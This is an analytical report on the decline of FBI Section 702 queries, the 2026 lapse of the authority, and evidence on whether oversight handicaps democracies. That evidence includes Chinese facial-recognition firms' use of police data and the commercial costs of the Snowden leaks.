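The rules on US person queries changed in steps, and the number of queries fell almost throughout. A query is lawful only if it is meant to find foreign intelligence, is framed narrowly, and rests on specific facts suggesting that it will find some. For years FBI staff often ignored this test, searching for people arrested during the 2020 protests and for more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The figures up to 2024 come from the Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), and the last from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Each year runs from December to November.

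| Year | US person queries | Change | New rules during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% | Databases leave out 702 data unless the user asks for it; a lawyer approves batches of 100 or more; users write out their reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% | Senior approval for searches on politicians, journalists and religious figures |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% | Disciplinary procedure; reasons come before the search; a lawyer approves every batch |
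| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% | RISAA: prior approval and an audit of every query |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% | |

The 2021 peak is a bad starting point for measuring the decline. Early that year the FBI ran very large batches of searches, in which one command looks up a whole list of names or addresses, for one investigation into foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure. Those batches account for most of the increase over 2020. Measured from 2020, the number of searches still fell 86% by 2022.

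Most of that first drop has a well-established cause. Until the summer of 2021, a search in the FBI's main databases included Section 702 data unless the user switched it off, and many users did not know they were searching it. In June and August the bureau reversed the default. The FISA Court compared three months after the change with three months earlier that year and found a "precipitous decline", and the only apparent explanation it saw was the new setting. The short gap between the two periods makes other causes unlikely. Agents who had never meant to search the data lost little from the change. But the FBI had chosen the old default to make staff less likely to miss a threat, and some of the accidental searches may have found something useful.

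The FBI's changes of June to September 2023 are a likelier cause of the 90% drop in queries in 2024 than that year's law, RISAA. In those months the FBI introduced its disciplinary procedure, made users write their reasons before searching instead of afterwards, and required a lawyer's approval for every batch. Staff ran 53 batches in the autumn of 2022 and only one in the six months from September 2023. RISAA's supporters credit the law with the drop, but it took effect on 20 April 2024, nearly five months into the reporting year. At the average pace of 2023, staff would have run about 22,000 queries before then, yet they ran 5,518 in the whole year. So the pace must have fallen by at least three quarters before anyone needed permission for an ordinary query.

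Batches also make the count a poor measure of investigators' work. Three lists as long as the list of campaign donors would match the total for 2023. An office that stops running a few such lists can cut its count by tens of thousands without dropping any investigations.

The FBI first reported up to 3.4 million queries for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article that argues for a warrant requirement. The bureau later stopped counting repeated searches for the same term. The table seems to use the newer method throughout, so the change shouldn't distort the trend.

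Just Security's chief objection is that some searches were never counted. The FBI's main Section 702 database had a filter that let users reading a foreign target's messages pick out one of the people in contact with the target. Justice Department lawyers learned of it in August 2024 and decided that each use was a separate query. The system had not recorded these uses or required a reason or approval for them. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, then restored it in a version that records each use. The true totals for 2024 and part of 2025 are therefore higher than the table shows, but nobody knows by how much.

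The filter could account for the fall only if staff had switched to it from ordinary searches. Between 1,500 and 2,500 people searched Section 702 data in the year after RISAA. To account for the whole drop from 57,094 to 5,518, each would have had to use the filter some 20 to 35 more times a year than before. There is no evidence that this happened, though it is possible, and the batches disappeared at the same time for reasons unrelated to the filter. The gap in the records may matter more for the rise in 2025, part of which could be filter searches that the FBI had begun to record.

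### Whether the FBI lost anything

Staff time is the smaller part of the burden. Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 US person queries from the year after RISAA, a figure that includes repeats. Even if the form, the approval and the later questions took two hours per query, the total would be about a year's work for nine people. The effect on operations depends on the searches that staff did not run.

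Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the Office of the Inspector General they were very worried that those missing searches would lead the bureau to overlook a threat. They attributed the missing searches to paperwork, fear of discipline, and "audit fatigue", the weariness of answering repeated questions from different auditors about the same search. Several had heard colleagues call the disciplinary consequences "FISA jail". Since many searches find nothing, an agent might reasonably decide that one more was not worth the trouble.

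The evidence for this is weak. The Inspector General's team interviewed 26 people, and none of those who ran searches admitted to being reluctant, only to having heard that others were. Nobody at the FBI, the Justice Department or the inspector general's office had analysed why the number fell. The denials are also weak evidence, since an agent has little reason to tell an inspector that he skipped lawful work out of fear.

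The FBI's discipline appears mild. Between June 2023 and November 2024 the bureau examined more than 800 incidents and found negligence in six. All six employees lost access to the data until they had retrained, and none had a second offence. The bureau referred one other person for possible deliberate or reckless misconduct. But the rules are strict about small mistakes. If an agent mistypes a name, he has no facts to justify searching for the name he typed, and the Justice Department reports the error to the FISA Court. Of the 68 queries that failed the legal test in the year after RISAA, 37 were typing errors and only 18 lacked sufficient facts. Some employees waited months for a decision, and the FBI could suspend their access in the meantime. That wait could deter employees even though the chance of punishment was below 1%.

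Since June 2023, one FBI field office has gone further than the law requires by demanding a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including those on foreigners. Its lawyers did not find the work unreasonable, and staff told the Office of the Inspector General that they appreciated the "top cover". This suggests that approval can also reassure people, since an agent has less to fear from later questions about a search that a lawyer has cleared. Most witnesses elsewhere thought that ordinary approvals came quickly enough, but approval for searches on politicians and journalists, which must come from the deputy director, could take weeks or months. The deputy director at the time turned down a few, and the FBI keeps no record of refusals, so nobody can check what it lost through them.

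The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff found that these sensitive searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. If fear were driving the whole decline, they should have fallen most, because they carry the greatest risk for the person who runs them. The rise might reflect better labelling or a different set of investigations, but it is hard to reconcile with a workforce too frightened to search.

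Some of the burden is also avoidable. Every US person query now gets one review beforehand and two audits afterwards. The second audit, by the FBI's own auditors, largely repeats the first, and the inspector general's team recommended that the bureau end the duplication. Witnesses described the main database as "antiquated" and "clunky", and the FBI can't build the approval form into it. Almost all of them wanted a practice version where new agents could learn to write searches without risking a violation.

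### What the searches found

The share of searches that return data is better evidence than interviews. According to government figures, about 38% of the FBI's US person queries returned Section 702 data in 2024 and about 28% in 2025.

| Year | Queries | Share returning data | Queries returning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5,518 | 38% | about 2,100 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 28% | about 2,080 |

Staff ran about 1,900 more queries in 2025 but got data back no more often. If over-cautious agents would have skipped those extra searches a year earlier, they would have missed little.

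A rough comparison with earlier years is possible. Just Security, also citing government statistics, estimates that between 62% and 98% of searches would need no warrant under most reform proposals, because they would find no contact between the American and a foreign target. That means between 2% and 38% do find such contact, and the 38% matches 2024. If the 2% describes 2022, before most of the rules, about 2,400 of that year's 119,383 queries found something. On that assumption, the FBI gave up about 114,000 searches and a few hundred results, which is close to the earlier ranked-search example in which staff drop the least promising half. However, the article doesn't give a year for its lower figure, and rounding alone could put the number of successful queries in 2022 anywhere from 1,800 to 3,000.

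The data a search returns is not necessarily useful, and an empty result sometimes helps to clear somebody. One lost result could also matter more than the other few hundred together. The FBI could check what was lost by running the lawful searches that agents skipped in a sample of recent investigations, but it has not published any such exercise.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff think the decline suggests that the reforms deter unnecessary searches, but they worry that paperwork, audits and fear of reprisal also deter some necessary ones. Agencies told the staff that US person queries had helped avert several threats to life and infrastructure since 2023. The public version of the staff's report does not include the number of threats, and only the agencies know how many searches it took to help avert them. The board has not voted on the report because it lacks a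 quorum.

Just Security argues that audit fatigue is a reason to move the decision to a court. A judge's approval would replace several layers of internal checking, and an agent who asked for too much would risk only a refusal. The fall in the number of searches helps this argument, since officials used to say that warrants for hundreds of thousands of searches would overwhelm the courts. If only searches that find something needed a warrant, there would now be about 2,100 a year, roughly as many as all the applications the government filed with the FISA Court in 2006. At McConnell's disputed figure of 200 hours each, they would occupy about 210 full-time staff, far more than the present system does, though a warrant for a search might need a much shorter application than a wiretap. The promise of a fear-free process also looks optimistic given the experience of the wall, when agents feared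 the FISA Court more than their own managers, although the court was punishing false statements then.

### The President's Daily Brief

Officials most often defend Section 702 by citing its share of the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary that the intelligence agencies prepare each morning. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that 59% of the brief's articles contained Section 702 information from the NSA in 2024, and 63% in 2025. The programme still contributed to most of the articles in 2024, even though the FBI ran about 90% fewer US person queries that year than in 2023.

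The 63% share can't show that the search rules did no harm, because they limit what FBI staff may look up in data the government already holds, not what the NSA collects or reports. The government had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, and the FBI receives data on only about 3% of them. If an agent skipped a search that would have linked a man in Ohio to a bomb-maker abroad, the NSA would still report on the bomb-maker and his name would still reach the president. The article would still count towards the 63%, and the share would not reflect the missed link.

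The share is better evidence for the value of collection, which a lapse of the law would threaten. But it is only an upper limit on how much the briefing depends on Section 702, because an article counts whether Section 702 supplied all of it or a single detail that another source could have confirmed. House Speaker Mike Johnson went beyond this evidence when he warned that about 65% of the briefing depended on the authority. To measure that dependence, someone would have to remove the Section 702 material from a sample of articles and see what was left, much as Anderson's team did with British cases.

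### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702's expiry on 12 June 2026 looked like a chance to see what happens when a democracy gives up a major surveillance power. The day before, former attorney general Michael Mukasey and Jamil Jaffer called it self-sabotage in *Turning down the lights on US surveillance authorities* (Roll Call, 2026). Others who favoured renewal said the agencies would be flying blind.

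But the agencies kept collecting. The law allows collection to continue until the FISA Court's current yearly certification expires, even if Congress has let the authority lapse. The court approved the latest certification in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, as Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, and companies still have to hand over data. Some lawmakers feared that a company might go to court and stop cooperating while the case was pending. According to McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, advocates on all sides expected such a challenge to fail eventually.

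A month later the alarm had faded. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that the House was waiting for the Senate and neither was in a hurry, although nobody had yet tested in court whether the certification was enough. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman, said that the programme was "sort of dark, it's not really dark". In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA's director wrote to Congress asking it to restore the law. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), they warned that delay would put lives at risk at home and among troops abroad, but the warning did not describe any harm since June.

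The country has not yet gone without Section 702, so critics can't cite the quiet months since the lapse as proof that it is unnecessary, and supporters can't cite the lapse as evidence of danger. A before-and-after comparison will be possible only from March 2027, and only if Congress fails to act before then. The public record of the programme has also become thinner. In September the administration missed the legal deadline for declassifying a FISA Court opinion, according to Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*.

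The reasons for the lapse also bear on the handicap claim. The House had passed a three-year extension in April, but it stalled in the Senate. A group of Republicans held out for a warrant requirement, so a dispute over a constraint helped put the power at risk. Democrats withdrew their support because President Trump had made Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, temporary head of the intelligence agencies. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said it was "irresponsible" to expect Americans to trust such people with their privacy. All but seven House Democrats, joined by 19 Republicans, voted down a short extension on 11 June. This fits Goldsmith's argument that outside checks make a power easier to keep. Congress had accepted weak checks on Section 702 while it trusted the people in charge, and many members stopped accepting them when they lost that trust.

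In early December renewal was still unsettled, and supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, takes over. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, has said that waiting would produce "a very different 702", according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). Himes would prefer to "take the win that's on the table", a remark that Demand Progress, a campaign group, criticised in its press release *Jim Himes Betrays Dems by Endorsing Trump’s Surveillance Agenda* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. More than 25 civil society groups have asked Congress to keep the extension out of the defence bill. If Congress passes it in that bill without a warrant rule, the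 FBI's searches will probably continue under the current approvals and audits, although RISAA's requirement that the Justice Department audit every query was due to end in April 2026.

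## Cross-country statistics on oversight, democracy and innovation

If distrust of officials can put a power such as Section 702 at risk, strong checks should make secret powers easier to keep and use. Democracies with such checks should then do at least as well in conflicts as those without. Political scientists have tested this prediction by comparing countries. Economists have compared countries to see whether democracy helps innovation, and some have studied Chinese companies that work with police surveillance data. The studies of those companies provide the best statistical evidence that legal and oversight constraints handicap democracies.

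### How later disclosure could make secrecy easier

An older version of the handicap claim is about war. Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, quotes John F. Kennedy's view that a democracy is "at a disadvantage" against a state organised mainly for war. Herodotus had argued the opposite about ancient Greece, and Desch concludes, as his subtitle states, that the type of regime "hardly matters" for victory. But that debate compares democracies with autocracies, which differ in many ways besides oversight. Comparing democracies with one another comes closer to isolating the effect of oversight.

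Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, made that comparison to test a theory about secrecy. A leader can use secrecy to hide a plan from an enemy, but also to hide a blunder or a crime from voters. Voters can't tell which it is while the secret lasts, so cautious ones will hesitate to supply money, soldiers or votes. Colaresi's answer is retrospective oversight, meaning institutions that later reveal secret information. By then the enemy gains little from it, but officials know from the start that their actions will be reviewed.

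Oversight can increase the amount of secret work a government does. Suppose a parliament gets 100 funding requests for secret operations and can't tell the sound ones from the abuses. Seventy are sound, and each benefits the country by 1 unit. The other 30 are abuses, and each does 3 units of harm. Funding them all yields 70 − 90 = −20, so parliament refuses, and the country loses the 70 sound operations. Now suppose investigators will open the files in a few years, and this deters officials from proposing 20 of the 30 abuses. Funding the remaining 80 requests yields 70 − 30 = 40, so parliament agrees.

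The argument depends on how well disclosure deters abuse. Colaresi's book *Democracy Declassified* (2014) points to Watergate, which forced Richard Nixon to resign, and to the Iran-Contra affair, which reduced Ronald Reagan's popularity and his influence over Congress. Both men faced these consequences while still in office. A leader who expects the files to be opened after retirement has less to fear. In 2014, even after the Senate had published its report on brutal interrogations, John Brennan, then head of the CIA, would not say whether a future president might order them again.

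Voters must also care about disclosure, and Hernes, who once headed the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, doubts that many do. In a review of the book, Hernes writes that most citizens and politicians accept the need for secrecy and don't much want to be told more. Hernes adds that officials who know the secrets sometimes regret this because they take the blame alone when an operation fails. If people support secret work without asking about it, promising to disclose it later can't win much more support.

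### Whether overseen democracies win more disputes

Colaresi built a dataset of the institutions in each democracy that can force secrets out. It covers freedom of information laws that apply to national security, the powers of legislatures to investigate, and the freedom of the press. The analysis of disputes uses a Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Each country *i* has a strength *s*ᵢ, and its chance of beating country *j* is

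*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

Two equally strong countries each have a 50% chance of winning. If oversight raised one country's strength by half, its chance would rise to 1.5/2.5, or 60%. The model accounts for the opponent's strength, which a simple count of victories does not, so a country doesn't look strong merely because its disputes are with weak neighbours.

Colaresi found that democracies with effective oversight were more likely to win international disputes than those without it, and inflicted more casualties on their enemies. Democracies were most likely to win when they combined competitive elections with institutions that later reveal secrets. Colaresi's book on the major democracies from 1975 to 2005 also found that those with stronger oversight spent more on their armed forces, had more public support for military action, and won more of their crises against non-democracies.

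On their face, these results contradict the handicap claim, since the more constrained democracies did better. But casualties are a crude measure of success because they rise with the size of a war as well as with skill in fighting it. Higher military spending may show that voters trust a government they can check, as the theory predicts, but the spending may also come first and lead to oversight. A country with large armed forces and spy services has more to oversee than Iceland, which has no army.

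There are also few countries to compare, so a single one can produce the whole difference between groups. Suppose ten democracies with strong oversight together won 30 of 50 crises, and ten without it won 20 of 50. If the United States, in the first group, won 20 of its 25 crises, the other nine countries won 10 of 25, or 40%, the same rate as the second group. A researcher can adjust for military strength, but the data would still include no similar superpower with weak oversight to compare with the United States.

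Whether and when a democracy adopts oversight depends partly on its circumstances. Many of the early adopters were rich and stable, and had allies. A government that feels secure can let auditors into its secret files, whereas one at war may put this off, so success may lead to oversight as well as oversight to success. The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because scandals and failures prompt reform. Congress created its intelligence committees just after the defeat in Vietnam, when the agencies' reputation was at its lowest. Because oversight laws rarely change, statistical models have few before-and-after comparisons within a country and must rely mostly on differences between countries.

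The theory also has a middle step that these outcomes do not measure, as Bell and Machain pointed out in *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018). Colaresi had linked oversight to spending, support and success, but as far as they knew, nobody had shown that well-overseen democracies actually keep more secrets. They turned to data on private mobilisations, in which a government readies its forces without announcing it. This measures usable secrecy more directly than victory does, but the results are hard to interpret whether they support the theory or not. Governments often mobilise in public on purpose, to frighten an opponent into backing down, so a country that rarely mobilises in private may still be able to. The data must also omit any mobilisation that nobody discovered.

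Hernes raises the more basic problem that oversight bodies rarely look at foreign policy and mostly examine surveillance of the state's own citizens. If so, a strong oversight committee can hardly be the reason a country wins a border dispute, and is more likely a sign of something else about the country, such as competent government.

Tobias Gibson, a political scientist, recommends the book but disputes its advice to create more outside overseers. In Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014), he objects that the book leaves out inspectors general because they sit inside the executive branch, although their powers grew in the same years. He also argues that when several bodies share a burdensome duty, each prefers that another do it, so adding overseers may reduce oversight. A country that scores highly for its number of institutions may therefore not have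 the most scrutiny.

Gibson would rather have Congress examine secret policies when they begin than long afterwards. He cites James Clapper, who was director of national intelligence when Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents. Clapper said that if officials had explained the bulk telephone records programme to the public after the September 11 attacks, "We wouldn't have had the problem we had." Clapper's remark supports Colaresi's view that secret programmes need public consent, but it suggests that openness at the start can also win consent, at least when knowing that a programme exists would not greatly help an enemy.

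### Democracy and patents

Winning disputes is only loosely related to leading in technology. Research on democracy and innovation usually starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that open societies correct their mistakes better because people in them are free to criticise. Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017) note in *Does democracy cause innovation?* that democracies innovate more than autocracies on average. But democracies are also richer on average, and rich countries file more patents whether or not they are democratic. The researchers therefore asked whether innovation grows when a country becomes democratic.

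South Korea shows why democracy's effect on innovation is hard to measure. It held free presidential elections in 1987 and has since become one of the world's heaviest patenters. But its incomes, schools and exporting companies had been growing fast for two decades under military rule, so its patents would surely have risen anyway. Researchers therefore follow many countries over time and compare those that changed regime with those that did not. Using several such methods on worldwide data, Gao and colleagues found no support for Popper's hypothesis that democracy promotes innovation. This held across different measures of innovation.

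That result removes one argument against the handicap claim, that freedom will reliably produce enough extra invention to offset the effects of the rules that come with it. It doesn't show that democracy slows innovation.

In *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues concluded the opposite, that democracy promotes innovation. They measured innovation by patent and trademark applications in 132 countries from 1980 to 2017, and used earlier values of the data to reduce the risk of mistaking an effect for a cause. Trademarks are a weak sign of technical progress, because companies also register them for new brands of existing products. Still, two careful teams with broadly similar data disagree, which probably means that any direct effect of democracy is small or varies a lot between countries.

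*Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* offers a way to reconcile these findings. Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024) propose that democracy affects innovation indirectly, through either market-friendly institutions or information processing, which is roughly how well a society gathers and uses information. They found that it works mainly through information processing. If they are right, a regression that looks only for a direct effect could easily miss democracy's influence. But splitting an effect into channels requires assuming that nothing else drives both the channel and the outcome, and a well-educated population would plausibly improve both information processing and innovation.

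The largest estimates concern academic freedom alone. *Academic Freedom May Lead to Economic Growth through Innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) examined 157 countries from 1900 to 2015 and found that countries with more academic freedom filed more patents, and that later patents cited theirs more often. According to R&D Today, a one-standard-deviation increase in academic freedom was associated with 41% more patents two years later and 29% more citations per patent five years later. Academic freedom constrains governments in a loose sense, since it stops them from choosing what their scientists may study or say. If the estimates are anywhere near right, this constraint has helped the countries that accepted it.

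The time lags make it less likely that patents caused academic freedom, but they don't rule out a common cause. A country that spends a decade building good universities may well get freer professors first and more patents soon after. An effect of 41% is also suspiciously large for academic freedom alone, and some of it is probably due to other improvements at the time.

None of these studies measures the rules that the handicap claim is about. A democracy index rises when a country starts to hold free elections, but it hardly changes when parliament passes a privacy law or auditors get access to wiretap files. Sweden could double the paperwork for its AI companies and remain as democratic as before. The regressions therefore test whether democracy as such holds technology back. They give no good reason to think it does, but a particular rule still could.

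### Chinese companies with police data

Rules that keep citizens' data away from companies may be among the constraints that significantly handicap democracies. Facial recognition software is trained on very large numbers of faces, and the Chinese police film more of them than any company could. In 2019 the founder of a leading Chinese AI company said, "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

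Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, measured how access to government data affects companies' innovation. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found 28,023 police and other public security contracts involving at least one of these companies. One 2018 contract with a police department in Heilongjiang required a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. They then counted each company's new software in the official register where Chinese companies must record releases, and used a language-processing program to sort it into products for the government and products for commercial customers such as shops.

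The three economists compared two groups of companies that had won police contracts. One group got their first contract in a prefecture (a district below the province) with more surveillance cameras per head than the median, and the other in a prefecture with fewer. They called the first kind of contract data-rich and the second data-scarce. Comparing companies with and without contracts would not have isolated the effect of data, because a contract also brings money, prestige and friends in the local government. If both kinds of contract bring similar money and prestige, any extra growth after a data-rich contract should come from the data.

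Three years after their first contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-scarce ones, a gain of 20.2% over their output before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more products for the government, a gain of 51.9%. The commercial gain matters more for competition between countries, because serving the police could have drawn engineers away from other customers. The standard error implies a wide range for the commercial gain, from about 0.8 to 2.9 products, and the estimate fell to 0.5 at eighteen months before rising again.

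The companies with data-rich contracts started out older and with more capital, averaging $35 million against $20 million for the others. But before the contract the two groups were releasing software at a similar pace, and the gain remained when Beraja and colleagues adjusted for company size, contract value and local wealth. It also remained when they left out contracts in Beijing and Shanghai or in a company's home province, where political connections would matter most. Companies submitted lower bids for data-rich contracts, which suggests that they were willing to give up money for the data.

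The number of nearby cameras is only a proxy for how much video a company received, which nobody observed. Government data also explain the smaller part of the growth. Companies with data-scarce contracts released about 5.8 more commercial products in the three years after signing, compared with about 7.7 for companies with data-rich contracts. Some of the 5.8 would have come without any contract, since growing companies are more likely to win contracts, but the comparison suggests that being a supplier to the state may matter more than getting its data. A democracy can buy software from its own companies without changing its privacy laws.

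The companion study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), found that Chinese districts bought more facial recognition software in the quarter after political unrest. It also compared companies that won their first police contract after a quarter of above-median local unrest with companies that had no contract. Within two years, the contract winners had released about ten more products, an increase of 48.6%, and about five of the ten were commercial.

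Unrest may be more common where business is booming, and a boom would also boost software. The economists therefore used the weather to predict unrest. They reasoned that when protests break out elsewhere in China, a local protest is more likely on a dry, calm day, while rain keeps people at home. Weather has no obvious way to improve a company's software except through unrest. As a further check, they compared police contracts with contracts from other government bodies, such as schools, in the same places with unrest.

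| Comparison, two years after the contract | Extra products | Of which commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Police contract after unrest, against no contract | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| Same, with unrest predicted from weather | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Police contract, against another government contract in the same places | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| Same, adjusted for company size and contract value | 4.0 (could be zero) | 2.0 (could be zero) |
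| Same adjustment, with unrest predicted from weather | 4.1 | 1.6 |

The gain is positive in every row, but it shrinks by more than half when the comparison is limited to companies of similar size with contracts of similar value. Beraja and colleagues reply that adjusting for contract value removes too much, since money is one of the ways a police contract helps. That is fair if the aim is to measure what repression does for the industry. But the adjusted figures are more relevant to the narrower question of what a democracy loses by restraining its police, because a democratic government could spend the same money on something else.

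The companies also became more competitive abroad. Those with police contracts were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies with other government contracts, though from a very low base. Companies that won no contracts did not release less software as a result, so the contract winners do not seem to have grown at the expense of other companies.

### How far the Chinese advantage reaches

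Facial recognition is the clearest case in which a lack of limits on the state has helped companies develop AI. Chinese companies took the top four places in a US standards agency test of facial recognition programs. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* reported that authoritarian states may have an "inherent and decisive advantage" over liberal democracies in that field.

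That goes beyond the economists' comparisons, which cover only Chinese companies. They show what more police data did for one Chinese company compared with another, not how far either was ahead of an American company. Measuring that would require knowing how much government data American companies could use and what they used instead. The economists themselves only ask whether surveillance states have an advantage in AI. In *AI-tocracy*, they add that they do not think Chinese AI innovation is mainly rooted in political repression, and that the products they counted are mostly small improvements.

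The autocracy that supplies the data also has drawbacks for innovators. The same economists cite Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, as an example of the threat to successful entrepreneurs, and say he was detained for months after angering the Communist Party. *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman 2021), an earlier version of the study of police data, warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth while distorting the direction of innovation and crowding out other uses of resources. The later study found no such harm among facial recognition companies, but it had no data on the rest of the AI industry, where surveillance work might have drawn engineers away from fields such as language.

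The result probably does not carry over to the general models that companies are now racing to build. These learn mainly from text and computer code, much of it public, while police cameras produce video. China's rules on politically sensitive material also limit what chatbot developers there can use. Where computing power limits progress more than data does, as Parrack assumes in arguing about the American lead, extra video would not help much even if a model could learn from it.

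The result could well carry over to fields where the state holds data that nobody else has. Beraja and colleagues name health records and satellite images. A company training a program to spot early cancers needs millions of scans with known outcomes, and in many countries public hospitals hold most of these. If privacy law keeps the scans there while hospitals in a rival country share theirs, the company will be slower, and text from the internet can't replace the scans. Robots and self-driving cars, which need to understand street scenes, might be another case.

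But democracies share such data too. The economists cite Britain's National Health Service, which signed a contract with Amazon for AI medical services. They say the contract would require access to patient data that is not public and could feed into Amazon's commercial products. Democratic governments have also funded innovation through the American defence research agency DARPA, whose work led to the internet, and through the Israeli military. A democracy's disadvantage in these fields therefore depends on the terms on which it lets companies use public data, such as removing names or keeping the records on government computers. Nobody has run the Chinese comparison on companies under such terms, so it is unclear how much of the 20% gain would remain.

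Etzioni argues in *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?* that dictatorships used to be at a disadvantage because total surveillance required huge numbers of informants, and that AI removes this disadvantage. Evidence from China in *AI-tocracy* partly supports this. Weather that favours protest raised unrest by about a quarter less where the police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition software, and by about half less where they had also bought more cameras. Police departments that bought the software hired fewer officers afterwards. Such surveillance helps an autocracy hold on to power at lower cost, which may be reason enough for a democracy to worry, but a regime that is safer from protest does not necessarily develop technology faster.

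## What weak oversight has cost in courts and markets

Beraja and colleagues measured what Chinese companies gained when the police shared data with them. State access to data can also lose a company business, because customers abroad may avoid a supplier whose government can read their data. Loose surveillance rules could therefore put companies at a competitive disadvantage, which is missing from the argument that oversight handicaps democracies.

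The best-documented case is American. Documents in Edward Snowden's leaks of June 2013 described PRISM, the programme through which the NSA collected emails and files from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Facebook under Section 702. The programme could collect the messages of these companies' foreign customers overseas.

### Forecasts of lost sales

Two months after the first leaks, *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?* (Castro, 2013) forecast that American cloud computing companies, which rent out storage and processing over the internet, would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion by 2016 as a result. Castro worked for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours policies to help the technology industry.

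Castro took existing forecasts of cloud spending outside the United States and assumed that American providers would win a smaller share of it.

| Year | Foreign market | US share without the leaks | US share, low-loss case | US share, high-loss case | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $75.9bn | 85% | 80% | 80% | $3.8bn |
| 2015 | $84.8bn | 80% | 73% | 70% | $6.4–8.5bn |
| 2016 | $113.9bn | 75% | 65% | 55% | $11.4–22.8bn |

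So the result depends mostly on the last row, where the assumed loss reaches 10 or 20 percentage points. Castro took those numbers from a survey of members of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, a few weeks into the scandal. Of the respondents outside the United States, 10% had cancelled a project with an American provider and 56% said they were less likely to use one. But a company that cancels one project may keep others, and angry customers often renew their contracts months later. Castro admitted that the data were "still thin".

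James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought Castro's forecast was too low because it counted only the reactions of foreign companies. He suggested the loss could reach $180 billion. Forrester later acknowledged that the first forecasts were high, and its *PRISM's Business Impact* put the three-year loss at $47 billion in potential revenue. Fewer than a third of non-US companies had moved data away from American partners, while more than 90% of those surveyed said the leak had led to more use of encryption. The $47 billion is still above Castro's upper figure, but it covers outsourcing as well as cloud services.

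By contrast, ITIF's *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* (2015) predicted that losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion, but gave no new total. Castro told Fortune (2015) that the think tank couldn't put an upper limit on its estimate because there was "no end in sight".

### What the sales figures show

Some companies lost business after the Snowden leaks. Cisco, the network equipment maker, warned in late 2013 that its quarterly revenue would fall about 10% and partly blamed a backlash in China. IBM, Microsoft and HP also reported lower sales there, and the web host ServInt reportedly lost more than half its overseas clients, according to Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms*. But Dawn's *Despite fears, NSA revelations helping US tech industry* (2013) reported that Google and Facebook, which the leaks had named directly, said privately that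 they felt little or no effect.

European cloud customers as a whole did not turn away from American providers. According to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), European companies' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now hold 70%. If distrust had been driving buyers away, European providers should have gained market share, or at least kept it.

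The losses were therefore almost certainly smaller than forecast, though these figures aren't proof of that for the years Castro had in mind. They begin in 2017, cover only Europe and leave out some kinds of cloud service. A small loss could also be hidden within a large gain. The European market was worth €61 billion in 2024, so each percentage point was worth about €610 million. If American providers would have held 73% without Snowden's disclosures, distrust was costing them €1.8 billion a year while their share rose.

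Share prices show more quickly what investors expected. In *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches*, Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues (2015) examined 27 disclosures between June 2013 and March 2014. They used the previous 150 trading days to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market, then compared the actual price with that prediction. By the end of the day of the news, the shares had fallen about 0.5% further than predicted, which is $1.5 billion for a company worth $300 billion. A day later the gap was 0.4% and no longer distinguishable from chance, so investors seem to have changed their minds overnight.

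However, the sample is poorly suited to this question. Only 18 of the disclosures concerned American companies, and some of the others concerned victims of spying, such as the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, which customers had no reason to suspect of helping the NSA. Many of the disclosures also fell on the same few days, so there were fewer than 27 independent tests.

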